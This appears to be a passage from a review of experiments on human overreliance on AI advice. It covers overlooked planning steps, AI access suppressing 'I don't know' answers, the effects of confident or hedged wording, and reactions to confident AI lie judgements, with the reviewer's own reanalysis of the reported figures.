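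In the first experiment, 200 people chose whether to ask for advice. Those with more confidence in the AI asked more often and submitted plans closer to its text. The missing step appeared in 15% of the plans made with advice and 30% of those made without it. In the second experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 300 people to plan two events with or without advice. Those with advice included 18% of the missing steps, and those without it included 25%. Seeing the AI's plan therefore caused people to overlook steps they might have thought of alone.

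Confidence in the AI did not predict whether people included the missing steps in either experiment. This is some evidence against the simple explanation that trust makes people check less, but it is not strong, because few people in any group included these steps and a gap is harder to notice than a false statement. Advice also made plans more complete overall, so relying on it had benefits. In the second experiment, people with more confidence in their own planning included more of the missing steps. Similarly, self-confidence was associated with more critical thinking in the survey by Lee and colleagues.

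The second experiment also shows that using an AI can increase confidence in it. People who received advice rated the AI more highly afterwards than people who did not, even though its plans had gaps. Colombatto and colleagues conclude that advice raised self-confidence too, but their results do not show an overall increase. The coefficients imply that advice raised self-confidence for people who started below average and lowered it for those who started above.

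### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

Confidence also affects whether people answer at all. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports the experiments that The Next Web described, in which payment raised accuracy slightly. Across five experiments, the researchers asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and always let them decline to answer. They chose questions that the language model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

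In three of the experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and received nothing for declining to answer. Participants with AI could choose whether to ask for its answer, except in experiment 4, where the answer appeared automatically.

| Experiment | Payment for accuracy | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
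|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Without payment, people with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some answers that would have been correct. Experiment 2 also measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. AI access raised average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9 without payment and from 37.7 to 73.5 with payment.

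When people were paid for accuracy, they asked the AI for help slightly less often, and their accuracy with it was 5 to 7 percentage points higher. In experiments 3 and 4, payment also made people with AI about 6 percentage points more likely to say they did not know. Payment did not significantly reduce the gap between people with and without AI, although Marcoccia and colleagues had expected it to change the AI's effect. It also did not reliably lower the confidence of people with AI. The payment rule in experiment 3 implies that people lost an average of about 6 cents per question with AI and half a cent without it.

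One explanation from the researchers is that a fluent answer lowers the confidence people need before they reply instead of admitting ignorance. The confidence ratings suggest a simpler possibility, that people with AI needed as much confidence as everyone else but overestimated their chance of being right. Under the payment rule, a person should answer whenever they think they are more likely to be right than wrong. People with AI reported an average confidence of 73.5, so answering made sense given what they believed.

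The researchers did not measure trust, and they leave open whether people trusted the AI, found it easier to commit to an answer already there, or mistook fluency for knowledge. Because they randomly assigned access to AI, the experiments do show that access changed people's answers and confidence.

### How confident the AI sounds

An AI's wording may add to people's confidence. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains that readers tend to take a statement without signs of doubt as confident. People who rate answers for training also often prefer ones that sound confident, whether or not they are correct, so training can reward sounding confident. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that people rely too much on overconfident models in more than one language.

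A clear presentation can have a similar effect. In *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), beginners who made charts with ChatGPT rated their confidence in its outputs at an average of 3.7 out of 5. Several said they trusted the charts because they looked clear, although the charts had an average of 2.4 design flaws. The study recorded both trust and checking, and participants checked little, but the charts' clarity could have both encouraged trust and hidden the flaws.

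People can also base their own confidence on how certain the AI is. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated their confidence in their decisions from 1 to 7. Their ratings were about 0.25 points higher when the AI's certainty was high than when it was low, but only about 0.14 points higher when its advice was correct than when it was incorrect.

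Signs of doubt help people tell correct answers from incorrect ones only if they appear more often on the incorrect ones. Suppose an AI hedges on 60% of its incorrect answers and 20% of its correct ones, and a person accepts 90% of plain answers and 50% of hedged ones. The person accepts 82% of the correct answers and 66% of the incorrect ones, a d' of about 0.50, without judging their content. If the AI hedged equally often on both kinds, d' would be zero, and more hedging would only make the person accept fewer answers. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, described in *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), hedging similarly lowered confidence and acceptance but did not improve accuracy.

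An AI's confidence does not always make it more persuasive. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) had 373 people judge whether written accounts of events such as car accidents were true. Participants saw a fictitious AI's judgement on a scale from "lie" to "truth", then gave their own on the same scale. The AI was right 54% of the time for some participants and 89% for others. When the AI judged an account to be a lie, the more confident it was, the further participants' ratings were from its own.

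This result comes partly from how the researchers measured disagreement. On a scale from 0 (certain lie) to 100 (certain truth), someone who rates every account at 55 will differ by 10 points from an AI that gives 45, and by 50 points from one that gives 5. The gap grows with the AI's confidence even if the person ignores the AI. People are generally reluctant to call others liars, which would make the gap larger for accusations than for judgements of truth.

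The published averages suggest that people followed the AI to some extent. With the 54% accurate AI, their average rating was about 47 when it predicted a lie and 67 when it predicted the truth. Its predictions were almost unrelated to the facts, so most of that 20-point difference must reflect the AI's influence. The researchers assigned the AI's confidence at random, so its predictions were no more likely to be right when its confidence was high, and it was reasonable to give that confidence little weight.

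Participants still lost accuracy by departing from the better AI's judgements. Given a random true account and a random false one, the 89% accurate AI would rate the true one as more truthful about 90% of the time, compared with 76% for the people it advised. After the task, Loconte and colleagues asked participants who had performed better, themselves or the AI, but did not use a general trust scale. People who favoured themselves had tended to depart further from the AI's judgements (correlation 0.34). More trust in an AI this accurate would probably have helped them.
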